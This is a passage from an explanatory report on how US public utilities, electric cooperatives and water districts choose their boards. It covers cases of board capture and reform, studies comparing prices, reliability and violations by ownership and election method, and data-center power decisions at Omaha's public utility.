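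*Grassroots Democracies?* also reports that directors and their friends and relatives received free or discounted services, and that Hill threatened to fire employees who questioned this. Paying nine directors $50,000 each would have cost $25 a meter, too little to make most customers investigate, but the pay gave the directors a strong reason to keep their seats.

### Safeguards that the cooperatives lacked

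Public law would have made each of these methods harder to use. In Nebraska, the same chapter of state law governs elections for power district boards and other public offices. Board candidates appear on the same nonpartisan ballot as candidates for those offices, terms last no more than six years, and the secretary of state oversees the process. A power district's board can't cancel an election over low attendance at a meeting, or collect blank ballots and fill them in.

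The laws that created cooperatives gave them more freedom. The Rural Electrification Administration, their federal lender, wrote a model law in the 1930s that 30 states adopted in full or in part. The model law left most decisions about meetings and elections to each cooperative's bylaws. Texas's version requires an annual meeting, but a cooperative that fails to hold one doesn't lose its legal status. The model law also allowed proxies and nominating committees, though it didn't require either.

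Open-meetings and public-records laws address a different problem, which is that members can't object to what they don't know about. Rappahannock's board argued that the cooperative was a private business and that the state's freedom of information law did not apply. The board closed its meetings to members and for years did not publish what each director earned. Black Warrior didn't tell members when or where its board met.

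A public utility can also claim to be private. *Sierra Club v. Salt River Project* (Bernier, 2025) describes an Arizona Court of Appeals ruling that the public records law covers the power district of Salt River Project (SRP), even though the utility is partly private.

Public elections don't guarantee that a board resembles its customers. ACORN International (2022), an organizing group that campaigns for more diverse boards, found that women held 12.6 percent of cooperative board seats nationally. In Nebraska, where the group counted power districts together with cooperatives, women held 12 of 248 seats, or 4.8 percent.

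### Public boards: Central Basin and Imperial

Central Basin Municipal Water District held public elections and was subject to California's open-meeting and public-records laws, but its board still misused its position. The district sells imported water wholesale to cities and water companies in southeastern Los Angeles County, so its voters get their water bills from those suppliers, and many probably don't know the district exists.

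*Central Basin Municipal Water District* (California State Auditor, 2015) found that the district's five elected directors had failed to provide proper leadership. In 2010 they set up a $2.75 million trust fund for legal expenses without adequately informing the public. The district often avoided competitive bidding for contracts and spent money on things that had little to do with supplying water. After its insurer canceled its coverage, the district paid more for a replacement that covered less.

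Despite the open-meetings law, the board created the fund largely out of public view. But the state had the authority to examine the district's books, while Rappahannock's members had no such authority when they wanted to know what their directors earned.

The Imperial Irrigation District, in California's southeastern desert, is a less clear example of capture. It supplies both electricity and water, and it has the largest single claim on the Colorado River, about 3.1 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Farms use about 97 percent of its water, and for years they paid $20 an acre-foot. *The 20 Farming Families Who Use More Water From the Colorado River Than Some Western States* (Desert Sun and ProPublica, 2023) describes how concentrated the benefits are.

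All registered voters in the district can vote for its five directors, and most of these voters live in towns. Town residents could outvote the farmers, but they have less reason to follow water policy closely. Many also depend on farming for their jobs, so a board that keeps water cheap for farms may be doing roughly what its voters want. The low price is good evidence that farmers have influence, but it doesn't prove that they control the board against everyone else's wishes.

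The board has also fought farmers over who owns the water. In 2013 it adopted a plan for dividing water among farms, cities and industry during shortages. Michael Abatti, a farmer and former director, sued, and a trial judge ruled that farmers had an ownership interest in the district's water rights. The district appealed, which a board completely under the growers' control would probably not have done. In *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District* (2020), a state appeals court largely reversed the ruling. It found that farmers have a right to water service, but that the district holds the water rights in trust for all its users. The court agreed with Abatti, however, that the plan had treated farms unfairly compared with other users.

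### Customer money and Salt River Project's political committee

SRP's staff can also influence politicians outside the utility through its Political Involvement Committee, which collects contributions from employees and gives money to candidates and parties. Laws prohibit businesses from contributing directly to candidates, so the committee "is able to do what SRP cannot", according to its *Our mission statement*.

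In August 2026, the Energy and Policy Institute's *Salt River Project customers pay to support political work* reported that customers were paying to run the committee. The Institute is a watchdog group and a persistent critic of utilities, but its main figures come from SRP's own budgets, which it obtained through public records requests. SRP budgeted $500,000 a year for the committee's expenses in fiscal years 2023 through 2025. That is almost twice what employees aimed to contribute to politicians, which was about $566,000 over two years.

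The 2025 budget included $240,000 for "external meals". In the two previous years, the entire $500,000 was listed under professional development. SRP also spent $55,000 in 2025 matching employees' political contributions with gifts to charities the employees chose. Managers suggested contribution amounts that rose with rank, up to $2,600 a year for the general manager's senior staff.

SRP confirmed to the Institute that customers fund the administrative costs, and said the money comes from water bills. Schuricht, its spokeswoman, said in Arizona Agenda's *SRP's political slush fund* that the committee helps policymakers understand water and power issues and how they affect customers. She said eleven employees approve the contributions, but SRP does not publish their names. SRP denied making one contribution on the Institute's list, $2,500 to a congressional candidate.

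John Travise, who joined the board of SRP's water association in 2026, called the arrangement "basically open corruption", but the published evidence doesn't support an accusation that strong. The committee gave to both parties, including $10,000 to a Democratic candidate for governor of New Mexico and $5,000 to the campaign of an Arizona Republican congressman, and the Institute did not show that anyone did SRP a favor in return. The better objection is that customers had no choice about paying. SRP has about two million power and water customers, so the cost averages roughly 25 cents each per year, too little for most to notice or complain about. Some of the money also goes to state politicians, and the legislature must approve any change to SRP's acreage voting.

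Arizona Public Service, an investor-owned utility in the same state, has spent far more. According to Arizona Agenda, it tried to influence the election of the commissioners who regulate it by giving more than $3 million in 2014 to groups that did not disclose their donors. Both candidates it favored won. Documents released years later showed that its total spending on such elections exceeded $10 million.

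### Pine Tree Power

In Maine, investor-owned utilities spent heavily to stop voters from creating a partly elected board. A referendum in November 2023 proposed replacing the state's two main electric companies, Central Maine Power and Versant Power, with a publicly owned utility called Pine Tree Power. Voters would have elected seven of its thirteen directors, and those seven would have chosen the other six for their expertise.

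The companies' owners spent about $40 million opposing the plan, while its supporters spent about $1 million. Roughly 70 percent of voters rejected it. Versant, one of the main opponents, was itself publicly owned through its parent company, Enmax, which belongs to the Canadian city of Calgary.

The existing utilities stood to lose their whole business in Maine, while any savings for households were uncertain and years away. The example of the 200 farms shows the same imbalance, but in Maine the companies used advertising to persuade a large electorate instead of relying on a small one.

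Their money probably doesn't explain the whole result. Voters had good reasons to hesitate, because nobody knew what a court would make the state pay for the two companies, and opponents put the cost at $13.5 billion. The governor and the union that represented many of the utilities' workers also opposed the plan. Some voters may have doubted that elected directors would run a power company well. Because spending was so lopsided, we can't know from the vote how Mainers would have judged the idea after hearing equally from both sides.

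### What removed captured boards

In 2018 *The State*, a South Carolina newspaper, investigated Tri-County's board and published what the directors were paying themselves. About 1,600 members petitioned for a special meeting, and the state's association of cooperatives called on the board to resign. In August, within months of the investigation, members voted overwhelmingly to dismiss all the directors, who then resigned. A special election in November produced a new board, chaired by Barbara Weston, a retired teacher.

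South Carolina's legislature then changed the law for every electric cooperative in the state. Cooperatives now have to disclose directors' pay, give public notice of board meetings, and allow early voting. The law also bans proxies, so a South Carolina board can't use them as Rappahannock's did.

Members of Black Warrior had sued and spent years organizing, but reform came partly through rules that many of them opposed. In 2017 the board proposed 25 pages of bylaw changes, which members had to accept or reject as a package. Critics feared the changes would strengthen the board's control, but a court refused to stop the vote and members approved the package. The board then used its new powers to allow voting by mail and to count mailed ballots toward the quorum. The old board had blamed absent members for decades, but enough of them took part as soon as they could vote from home. That November,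 about 3,000 people voted by mail and only 100 in person, and they elected three new directors.

Criminal investigations have also removed insiders. Pedernales's leaders stepped down only after one began, and prosecutors have also had to intervene at utilities with appointed boards. David Wright, who ran the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power from 2016 to 2019, took bribes from a lawyer who wanted a contract without competitive bidding. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six years in prison. Mayoral appointment and city council review had not prevented the bribery.

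The legislature made Central Basin's board less dependent on elections. The State Auditor had suggested that the cities and companies that buy the district's water could appoint its directors. A 2016 law went partway, giving these buyers three seats alongside the elected directors. The buyers understand the business and notice when a wholesaler wastes money, so they may supervise the district better than voters who have never heard of it. But they are also an organized interest with a direct stake in the price of water, and the law gave them formal power that such groups usually have to win through elections.

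A group that wins control of a board in an election can soon lose it. According to Arizona Agenda, the clean energy majority that SRP's voters chose in April 2026 was gone by late August. One of its members, Nick Brown, resigned, and the board appointed Thomas Galvin, a county supervisor, to replace him.

Rappahannock's members have tried petitions, regulators and the courts with only partial success. After reformers complained to the state in 2018, the board began publishing minutes, financial statements and directors' pay, according to Virginia Places. However, *Grassroots Democracies?* reports that members still had to request audited accounts in writing. Christopher Shipe, who later chaired the board, argued for its autonomy in *Direct Testimony of Christopher G. Shipe* (2018). A reformer told Energy News Network that a proposal to open board meetings might have survived in court if it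 had made an exception for emergencies (*Virginia advocates seek legislation to push rural electric co-ops on transparency*, 2022).

In February 2024 an appeals court ruled that the cooperative had wrongly kept members from voting on a proposal to require disclosure of directors' pay (Shanahan, *Appeals court ruling on REC utility favors each side*, 2024). By then the board had made such proposals harder to submit, a change the cooperative described as part of a clean-up of its rules. Proposals now needed signatures from 2.5 percent of members, or about 3,500 people, including some from each of the nine regions (Virginia Mercury, *Court says Rappahannock Electric Cooperative members can propose bylaw changes*, 2024). That is 140 times as many signatures as a board candidate needs, and close to Mitchell's losing vote total.

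## Prices, reliability and water quality under different boards

Publicly owned electric utilities charge households less than investor-owned utilities do, and their customers have fewer minutes without power. This is weak evidence about elected boards, because most publicly owned utilities don't have one. Most of the available figures compare public with private ownership rather than elected with appointed boards. There is less evidence on elections, and much of it concerns state officials who regulate private companies.

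### Electricity prices by type of owner

*Average Revenue per Kilowatt-Hour, 2024* (Tillmann, 2026) reports that households served by publicly owned utilities paid 17 percent less per kilowatt-hour than households served by investor-owned ones. Tillmann works for the public utilities' trade association, which advertises this gap, but he calculated the prices from the revenue and sales that utilities report to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics.

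Publicly owned utilities had the lowest household prices in 35 of the 45 states with comparable data. Six states illustrate the range.

| State | Publicly owned | Investor-owned | Cooperative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arizona | 13.5 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| California | 21.0 | 35.1 | 13.2 |
| Kansas | 14.3 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Massachusetts | 16.5 | 32.2 | – |
| Tennessee | 12.4 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| Washington | 10.6 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

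(Average household price in 2024, in cents per kilowatt-hour.)

Arizona, California and Washington all have large utilities with elected boards, but they are not among the 35 states because their cooperatives charge even less. In the Phoenix area, Salt River Project (SRP) charged households 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while its investor-owned neighbor, Arizona Public Service, charged 16.5. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save $30 with SRP. But landowners choose most of SRP's board by acreage, so its lower prices can't be credited to election by all customers. The city-owned utility in nearby Mesa charged 16.9 cents, slightly more than Arizona Public Service.

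Some state averages cover very few utilities. Nearly three-quarters of publicly owned utilities file a short federal form that doesn't separate households from businesses, so the household averages leave them out. Alaska's household average of 12.5 cents for publicly owned utilities comes from one utility, in Ketchikan. Several Alaskan villages whose utilities filed the short form paid more than 60 cents. Across all customers and utilities, Alaska's public average was 20.8 cents, above the investor-owned average of 17.5.

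The figures also omit households that buy from competing suppliers in states that allow it. Those households paid nearly 60 percent more, on average, than households with a full-service utility. Most live where an investor-owned company owns the wires, so leaving them out probably makes private power look cheaper than it is.

### Why the prices are hard to compare

Public utilities in the Northwest charge less partly because they and cooperatives have first claim to cheap federal hydropower. In Washington, both charge households much less than investor-owned companies do. Tennessee is a useful check because its public utilities and cooperatives buy nearly all their electricity from the same federal supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their average household prices are identical, even though they have different owners and choose their boards differently.

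Tax rules also help publicly owned utilities charge less. An investor-owned utility pays income tax and recovers the cost from its customers. Publicly owned utilities are largely exempt, although many make payments to local governments instead. They can also issue bonds whose interest is free of federal income tax. An investor who pays 20 percent tax keeps 4 percent from a taxable bond that pays 5 percent, and so should accept a tax-free bond that pays 4 percent. On $1 billion of debt, that difference saves a utility $10 million a year. Taxpayers across the country fund much of that saving, so it isn't evidence of better management.

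A public utility also has no shareholders to pay. This is an advantage, but it means there are no shareholders to absorb a loss, which is why customers in the Northwest are still paying for unfinished nuclear plants.

Density and how much electricity each customer uses affect prices even among utilities with the same kind of board. The table uses figures from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *2024 Utility Bundled Retail Sales* for four rural power districts, all with elected boards.

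| Power district | Customers | Megawatt-hours sold per customer | Average price (cents per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chimney Rock | 3,321 | 17.2 | 14.78 |
| Burt County | 4,314 | 21.0 | 14.41 |
| Butler | 6,568 | 32.2 | 9.64 |
| Cedar-Knox | 7,703 | 34.6 | 8.39 |

Chimney Rock charges 76 percent more per unit of electricity than Cedar-Knox, but it collected less per customer, about $2,500 compared with about $2,900. Poles and wires cost roughly the same however much electricity flows through them. A district that sells twice as much over similar lines can therefore charge much less per unit, and its directors may deserve no credit for the lower price.

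The mix of customers matters for the same reason. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and industrial customers less than 9, since a factory takes power at high voltage and needs less of the local network. Suppose two utilities both charge households 17 cents and factories 9 cents. One sells 80 percent of its electricity to households and the other sells 40 percent, with the rest going to factories. The first averages 15.4 cents overall and the second 12.2, even though their rates are identical.

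In Iowa, publicly owned utilities charged households and commercial customers less than investor-owned companies did, and charged industry only 0.2 cents more. Their overall average price was still slightly higher, at 9.3 cents compared with 9.1, so household prices are a better basis for comparison than overall averages.

Kwoka (2002), in *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry*, used a statistical model to try to account for differences in utilities' costs and subsidies. Publicly owned utilities still had significantly lower prices, and households benefited most. Kwoka thought the most likely reason was that private utilities are subject to regulation. Regulation is supposed to hold their prices down, but it may raise them because commissions generally let companies earn a return on what they invest, which gives them a reason to build more than they need.

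Lower prices need not mean lower costs, and the evidence on costs is less favorable to public ownership. Koh, Berg and Kenny, who studied electricity generation costs, describe the few earlier studies as far from conclusive. They point out that a 1975 study by Meyer, which found lower costs at public utilities, did not account for those utilities' lower interest rates or cheap hydropower. They also argue that oversight of public utilities is weaker in large jurisdictions, while shareholders can monitor a large private company about as well as a small one. They therefore expect public utilities' costs to compare less well with private companies' as the utilities grow. If they are right, a small town's success with its own utility is weak evidence that a much larger public enterprise would succeed.

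### Time without power

Utilities measure reliability mainly by how many minutes the average customer goes without power in a year. They add up the minutes each customer was cut off and divide by the number of customers. If 1,000 of a utility's 10,000 customers lose power for two hours, and there are no other outages that year, the average is 12 minutes. Interruptions of five minutes or less don't count.

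The American Public Power Association used federal data to calculate average outage times for 2013 to 2023. On days without a major event such as a hurricane, customers of publicly owned utilities lost power for a total of 65 minutes a year, compared with 136 for investor-owned utilities and 172 for cooperatives. Major events added about two and a half hours a year for customers of publicly owned utilities and about three hours more than that for customers of investor-owned ones.

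The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. customers experienced an average of nearly six hours of power interruptions* (2020) had earlier found the same ranking, with public utilities the most reliable and cooperatives the least, whether or not the figures included major events. The bigger national change has come from the weather. The agency reports that major events caused nearly nine hours of interruptions per customer in 2024, compared with an annual average of nearly four over the previous ten years, while ordinary interruptions stayed at about two hours a year.

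Elections may not explain the difference, since cooperatives' customers elect their boards, yet cooperatives have the most outage time of the three groups. Geography is the obvious explanation. Cooperatives mostly serve the countryside, where lines are long and a crew may have to drive an hour to find a fallen branch, whereas many public utilities serve a compact town. The averages don't separate towns from countryside, so we can't tell how much of the public utilities' lead would remain if we compared similar places.

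Snohomish County's public utility district (PUD) in Washington has an elected board, and its customers go without power for much longer than the national public-utility average of 65 minutes a year. Snohomish PUD's *2024 Reliability Report* (2025) gives an average of 183.2 minutes per customer in 2024, up from an adjusted five-year average of 120.9, excluding planned outages and days with major events. The county has a lot of forest, where trees can damage power lines, and a single year can be unusually bad. Voters judging their commissioners would learn more from a comparison with nearby utilities in similar terrain than from the national average.

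### Breaking environmental rules

Publicly owned facilities seem to comply less with environmental law than private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared the two under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. They expected public facilities to break the rules more often because of the politics of paying for compliance and punishing violations.

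When a water system needs a new filter, a private company can ask its state commission for a price increase to cover the cost, through a mostly legal procedure. A public manager needs approval from elected officials, who may fear the voters. The public manager also has less to fear from the regulator. A fine on a city utility falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only water supplier. Public agencies may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of fights over environmental law and its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

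For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. They chose these because public and private ones do much the same work. For water, they studied 4,277 systems that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89 percent of the water systems but only 11 percent of the power plants. They controlled for factors such as a facility's size, its past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years. For water systems, they also controlled for the water source and a rough measure of the system's age.

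| Type of violation | Average for all facilities | Estimated difference at public facilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| General breach of air rules in a given year | just over 11% | about 1 percentage point more (9% higher) |
| Serious, high-priority breach of air rules | just over 5% | about 1 percentage point more (20% higher) |
| Health violations per water system per year | 0.15 | 0.02 more (14% higher) |
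| Monitoring violations per water system per year | 0.69 | 0.18 more (29% higher) |

(The percentages in parentheses are Konisky and Teodoro's own calculations relative to the mean.)

A health violation means that the water contained too much of a contaminant or that the utility failed to treat it as required. A monitoring violation means that staff didn't take enough samples, analyze them properly or tell the public the results in time. Monitoring violations are the better test of management, because any utility can take samples on schedule, but some start with dirtier rivers or aquifers. In drinking water, public utilities did worst relative to private ones on monitoring violations.

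The differences in health violations are small in absolute terms. An extra 0.02 violations a year is one more violation at a typical public system every fifty years. When Konisky and Teodoro widened their analysis to every kind of facility that federal air rules cover, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect on violations, perhaps because the wider group included very different kinds of business.

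Konisky and Teodoro's evidence on punishment is more mixed than their summary suggests. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined, a statistically significant difference. They were about 1 percent less likely to receive any sanction at all, which was not a statistically significant difference. Public water systems were about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal enforcement, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro count the water result in their favor partly because their data cover nearly every system in the country. That coverage removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but chance still affects which violations occur and which ones officials pursue.

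Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that, other things being equal, public or private ownership made little difference to drinking water violations. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier analysis showed several differences between public and private systems, and that the two sets of results broadly agree after allowing for differences in method.

The main comparison counts everything from a federal hospital to a city water department as "public" and does not separate elected boards from appointed ones. The theory does give some reason for concern about elected boards, since directors who must face voters might be more reluctant to raise prices to pay for a new filter. But a board that deals only with water might be more willing to buy the filter, because it has no police budget or road repairs to put first.

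### The case for a separate election

The best-known argument for electing the people who control utility prices starts from the fact that a voter has only one vote for governor but cares about many issues. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) applies this to the state commissions that regulate private utilities. When a governor appoints the commissioners, voters who dislike the commission's decisions can object only by voting against the governor, and few will do so if they like the governor's position on schools or taxes. Utility companies, however, care a great deal about who regulates them.

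Suppose a state has one million voters, of whom 700,000 want a regulator who will keep prices low, but only 5,000 of those would change their vote for governor over electricity prices. If a candidate promises to appoint a regulator friendly to the industry, companies will pay for advertising that wins 20,000 votes. The candidate gains a net 15,000 votes from the promise, even though most voters disagree with it.

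In a separate election for the regulator, the same pro-industry position would start by losing 700,000 votes to 300,000. The industry would have to persuade more than 200,000 voters to switch sides on the one subject they were thinking about. Candidates therefore have a strong reason to side with consumers. Economists call this "unbundling" because it separates one issue from the others usually decided with it.

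The argument depends on voters knowing where the candidates stand, and it is weaker when very few people vote. Legal Planet's *The Politics of State Energy Deregulation* (2012) also objects that in single-subject elections, the regulated companies are often the only interest group with much at stake, so they pay for most of the campaigning. The article cites California's elected insurance commissioner, since insurers had contributed heavily to campaigns for that post. Arizona Public Service's spending on elections for its own regulators fits this objection well.

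### What happened to prices under elected regulators

Besley and Coate tested their argument on electricity prices. In an earlier version of the work, which Besley summarizes, they compared average prices for households, businesses and industry in 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. After adjusting for the year, each state's costs, and economic and demographic differences, they found that households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less in 1992 dollars, or very roughly $140 today.

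Because none of the 40 states changed its method, the study could not compare prices in one state before and after a change, only prices across states. Any difference between states that the controls missed would affect the estimate. Reverse causation is a particular worry because later work on 49 states between 1970 and 1997 found that states with access to cheaper ways of generating electricity were more likely to choose elections. Cheap power could therefore be a cause of electing regulators rather than a result.

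The same later work tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects how a state picks its regulators but has no other connection to prices. Elected regulators were still associated with lower prices. The method depends on the assumption that no other connection exists, and it is hard to find anything in state politics that clearly meets it.

Besley cites a 1994 paper by Smart, which used 1985 data and found that telephone prices were lower in states with elected commissioners. Kwoka found that electricity prices were also lower under elected commissioners than under those appointed by governors, and lower again where utilities' governing bodies met in public. But in Kwoka's results, industrial customers seemed to have more influence with elected commissions. This is some evidence against the idea that elections mainly empower households, though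 large employers may simply be good at campaigning.

These studies make it fairly likely that electing state regulators lowers prices somewhat. But all of these regulators oversee private firms, while a utility board runs the business itself, so the result may well not apply to utility boards. A regulator who refuses a price increase can make shareholders bear the cost. A public utility has no shareholders, so if its board keeps prices below costs, it must draw on savings, borrow, or put off repairs, and customers will pay eventually.

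The unbundling argument applies more easily to utility boards. A resident voting for a city council, like a voter choosing a governor, has to weigh electricity prices against issues such as policing and housing, while a separate utility election is only about the utility. The groups that gain from keeping the issues bundled would be different, though, and might be contractors, employees, large customers or a city treasurer who wants the utility's surplus for the general budget.

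### What low prices can cost

The same later work on 49 states also suggests that elected regulators are less willing to let companies pass higher costs on to customers. Customers welcome this when fuel prices jump. But a company that doubts it will recover its costs has less reason to build a power line or replace an old transformer, and the effects may not appear for ten or twenty years. None of the price studies can show whether consumers in these states were still better off once those effects appeared.

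Rating agencies notice sooner, and they also watch how readily publicly owned utilities raise prices. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in *Public Utility Regulation and Bond Ratings* (1995) that electric utilities had lower bond ratings in states that elected their regulators. If a lower rating adds a quarter of a percentage point to the interest on $2 billion in debt, the company pays an extra $5 million a year, and its customers will probably pay some of it. The $60 that households saved already reflects any of this extra interest that had reached their bills by 1997, so subtracting it would count it twice. The $60 would not reflect the cost of investments that companies never made.

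### Voting rights and drinking water in California

Drinking water allows a more direct comparison between suppliers whose customers can vote and those whose customers can't. A study published in *Nature Water* in October 2025 sorted California's water systems into three groups: fully democratic systems, those with limited voting rights (such as those where only landowners can vote) and those whose customers have no vote. The Los Angeles Times reported that 9 percent of the fully democratic systems were "failing" under the state's drinking water standards, compared with 13 percent of those with limited voting rights and a similar share of those whose customers have no vote.

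*Boiling point who runs your water* (2025), a fuller copy of the same article, reports that a quarter of the systems were in the group with no vote, which includes mobile home parks. It also reports that fully democratic systems had significantly fewer cases of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates contamination with sewage or animal waste. More than 700,000 people in California rely on failing systems, and another 1.8 million rely on systems that the state considers at risk.

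Fully democratic systems also tend to be larger, which could produce the same gap by itself. Suppose that 15 percent of small systems and 5 percent of large ones fail, whatever their voting rules. Suppose also that 40 percent of the democratic systems are small, compared with 80 percent of those with limited voting.

| Voting rights | Small systems | Large systems | Overall share failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
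| Full | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9% |
| Limited | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13% |

In this invented example, giving everyone the vote would not fix any of the systems. The real proportions may be quite different, but a system's size plausibly matters. A system with 200 customers may struggle to pay for a treatment plant or a full-time operator. Konisky and Teodoro also found fewer health violations at larger systems, even after excluding every system that served fewer than 10,000 people.

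Voting rights could still matter by affecting a utility's size. For example, residents with a vote might support a merger with a bigger neighbor, while the owner of a mobile home park could refuse one. A model that adjusted for size would then understate the benefit of voting.

A system can be "fully democratic" without an elected utility board, because residents of a city with its own water department can vote for the city council. The study is therefore better evidence about whether customers should have a vote at all than about whether they should elect a specialized board.

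Location also complicates comparisons. The UCLA Luskin Center for Innovation's *Who manages your water in Southern California and why it matters* (2025) covers 663 water systems, which have seven kinds of governance and serve 40 percent of California's population. Kern County had more than 1,500 water quality violations in a decade. A county's violation count depends heavily on how many systems it has and what is in its groundwater, so it is a poor measure of how well those systems are governed.

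### When a specialized board makes a difference

*Governing the Tap* (2009), by the political scientist Megan Mullin, compares special districts that supply drinking water with cities that run their own systems, looking particularly at how they price water. Mullin found that having a specialized government made the most difference where water problems were least severe, and that districts and cities behaved much more alike where problems were worse.

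The likely reason is that a city council gives water little attention when it is plentiful, and may leave old prices in place for years. A water board deals only with water, so it may respond to what residents want even when nothing has gone wrong. In a serious shortage, residents and newspapers force the council to focus on water too, and the board loses its advantage.

This supports having a separate board. But in the quiet years, when a specialized board has the most to contribute, few people vote and few reporters attend its meetings. The board can use that freedom to prepare for the next drought, or to favor its own members and friends. Mullin also compares specialized governments with general ones, not elected boards with appointed ones, and an appointed water board would have just as much time to think about water.

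### A study that would settle more

No published study appears to isolate the effect of having voters, instead of politicians, choose the board of a publicly owned utility. Kwoka's study comes closest, but the elected officials in it were state regulators. A price difference between utilities with elected and appointed boards today might have nothing to do with elections, because elected boards are more common at larger utilities and in power districts, many of which have access to federal hydropower.

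The most promising approach is to follow utilities that change how they choose their boards. Suppose a city replaces its appointed board with an elected one, and household prices rise from 12 to 13 cents over the next five years. At similar utilities nearby that keep their appointed boards, prices rise from 12 to 14 cents. The best estimate is that the change made prices 1 cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, and it removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as the price of natural gas.

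Comparing utilities that switched to elected boards with those that did not fails to isolate the board's effect if the two groups already differed. A city may well switch after a scandal or a steep price increase, and its prices or service might have improved anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing towns where referendums on the switch were close. Towns where 51 percent of voters approved an elected board are probably much like towns where 49 percent did, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the board.

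Numbers are the main obstacle. If 8 to 11 percent of the country's 1,998 publicly owned electric utilities have elected boards, there are only about 160 to 220 of them, and few will have changed method recently. Suppose the five-year change in price has a standard deviation of 2 cents among otherwise similar utilities. With 20 utilities that changed and 20 that did not, the standard error of the estimated effect is

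2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.63 cents

The usual 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 1.2 cents. A real saving of half a cent per kilowatt-hour, worth $5 a month to a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, would be too small to detect. With 200 utilities in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.4 cents, which is small enough to detect the saving.

Water districts are more numerous, so they may offer a better comparison, especially in California, where some independent districts have elected boards and others appointed ones. The eleven irrigation districts there that switched from popular to landowner voting are also worth studying, although they would show the effect of who can vote, not of holding elections.

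Besides price, a study would need to measure outage minutes, water quality violations, debt and the age of pipes and equipment, ideally for at least ten years after each change. An elected board that cut prices while letting its water mains decay would look successful for most of that time.

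## How elected boards are deciding on AI data centers

Elected utility boards already have some power over AI, because they decide whether a data center in their territory gets electricity from the utility, how soon, and at what price. Omaha's board has used this power more visibly than most. It has raised prices and kept a coal plant running, and the utility has begun to run short of electricity for new customers.

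### From request to contract

A company that asks a public power district for 200 megawatts (MW) to run a data center has often sent similar requests to other utilities but will build in only one place. The total of all requests therefore overstates what utilities will have to supply. Study fees and deposits discourage requests that aren't serious.

Engineers then check whether nearby lines can carry the load and whether the utility has enough generating capacity. They have to include a reserve margin, the extra capacity a utility must hold in case plants fail or the weather is worse than expected. The Southwest Power Pool, which coordinates the grid in Nebraska and much of the central United States, set this margin at 36 percent for the winter of 2026–27. If the data center runs at full power during the winter peak, the utility needs

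200 × 1.36 = 272 MW

of additional capacity. The amount it has to build may be higher still, because the Power Pool counts only part of a wind or solar farm's maximum output.

The utility then sets the price, either through a special tariff, meaning a published set of prices and conditions, or through a contract negotiated with the customer. Either can require a deposit, a minimum monthly payment, a minimum number of years and a fee for leaving early. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a private cooperative, proposed a data center tariff in April 2025. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2025), the cooperative said the tariff would divide risks between data centers and existing customers, and each data center would also sign a special contract. The cooperative needed the commission's approval, whereas a Nebraska power district's board sets its own prices, so no state commission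 checks whether the risks are divided fairly.

The board also has to choose how to supply the power. It can build gas plants, wind farms or batteries, buy electricity from others, or keep an old plant open. Most of these choices create costs that continue for decades, even if the customer leaves.

Suppose a utility with 419,000 customers borrows $600 million at 5 percent to build plants and lines for a data center, and repays it over 30 years at about $39 million a year. The data center closes after ten years, and selling the spare power to other buyers covers only $24 million of the annual payments. The remaining $15 million a year would cost each customer about $36 a year for twenty years. An exit fee of about $187 million, invested at 5 percent, would cover that shortfall for all twenty years.

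The take-or-pay contracts for the Northwest's unfinished nuclear plants left local utilities with this kind of risk. A well-written data center contract puts the risk on the data center company instead. But an exit fee is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt, so the utility also needs a deposit, a bank guarantee or a financially strong parent company's promise to pay.

### Omaha's coal plant

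The Omaha Public Power District (OPPD) has about 419,000 customers, according to *As Nebraska seeks to grow, Omaha's energy capacity is a major hurdle* (Yoganathan, 2026). During a winter storm in 2021, it had to cut power to groups of customers in turn to protect the grid. The Southwest Power Pool then required its members to hold more capacity in reserve, just as demand was growing.

OPPD says that it added 23,000 customers in five years and that demand rose by about 500 MW. If every new customer were a house using 5 kW at the peak, together they would add only 115 MW, so most of the growth must have come from large new customers, such as data centers, or from existing customers using more.

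OPPD had planned to stop burning coal at its North Omaha Station by the end of 2023. In 2022 the board postponed the change until 2026 and made it depend on new plants that could produce 600 MW, as the Omaha Daily Record recounts. On December 18, 2025, the board delayed it again, replacing the 2026 deadline with a series of planning steps. Three of the station's units would keep running mainly on natural gas and the other two on coal.

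Residents had told the board that they were tired of the goals changing and worried about their health. After OPPD posted a draft resolution for public comment in November, the board made it stricter. In the final version, the board instructed planners to assume that the two coal units would switch to gas and the other three would close. It also required itself to act within 120 days of finishing its next long-term supply plan. The residents' objections may have contributed to these changes, but they didn't stop the delay.

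OPPD told the public that demand was outpacing generation and that closing the station would risk "reliability gaps, especially during extreme weather". It also blamed permitting, supply chains, a shortage of workers and slow regulatory approvals, so data centers were one cause among several. The higher reserve requirement would have made the station harder to close even without them, though 500 MW of growth must have made the problem much worse.

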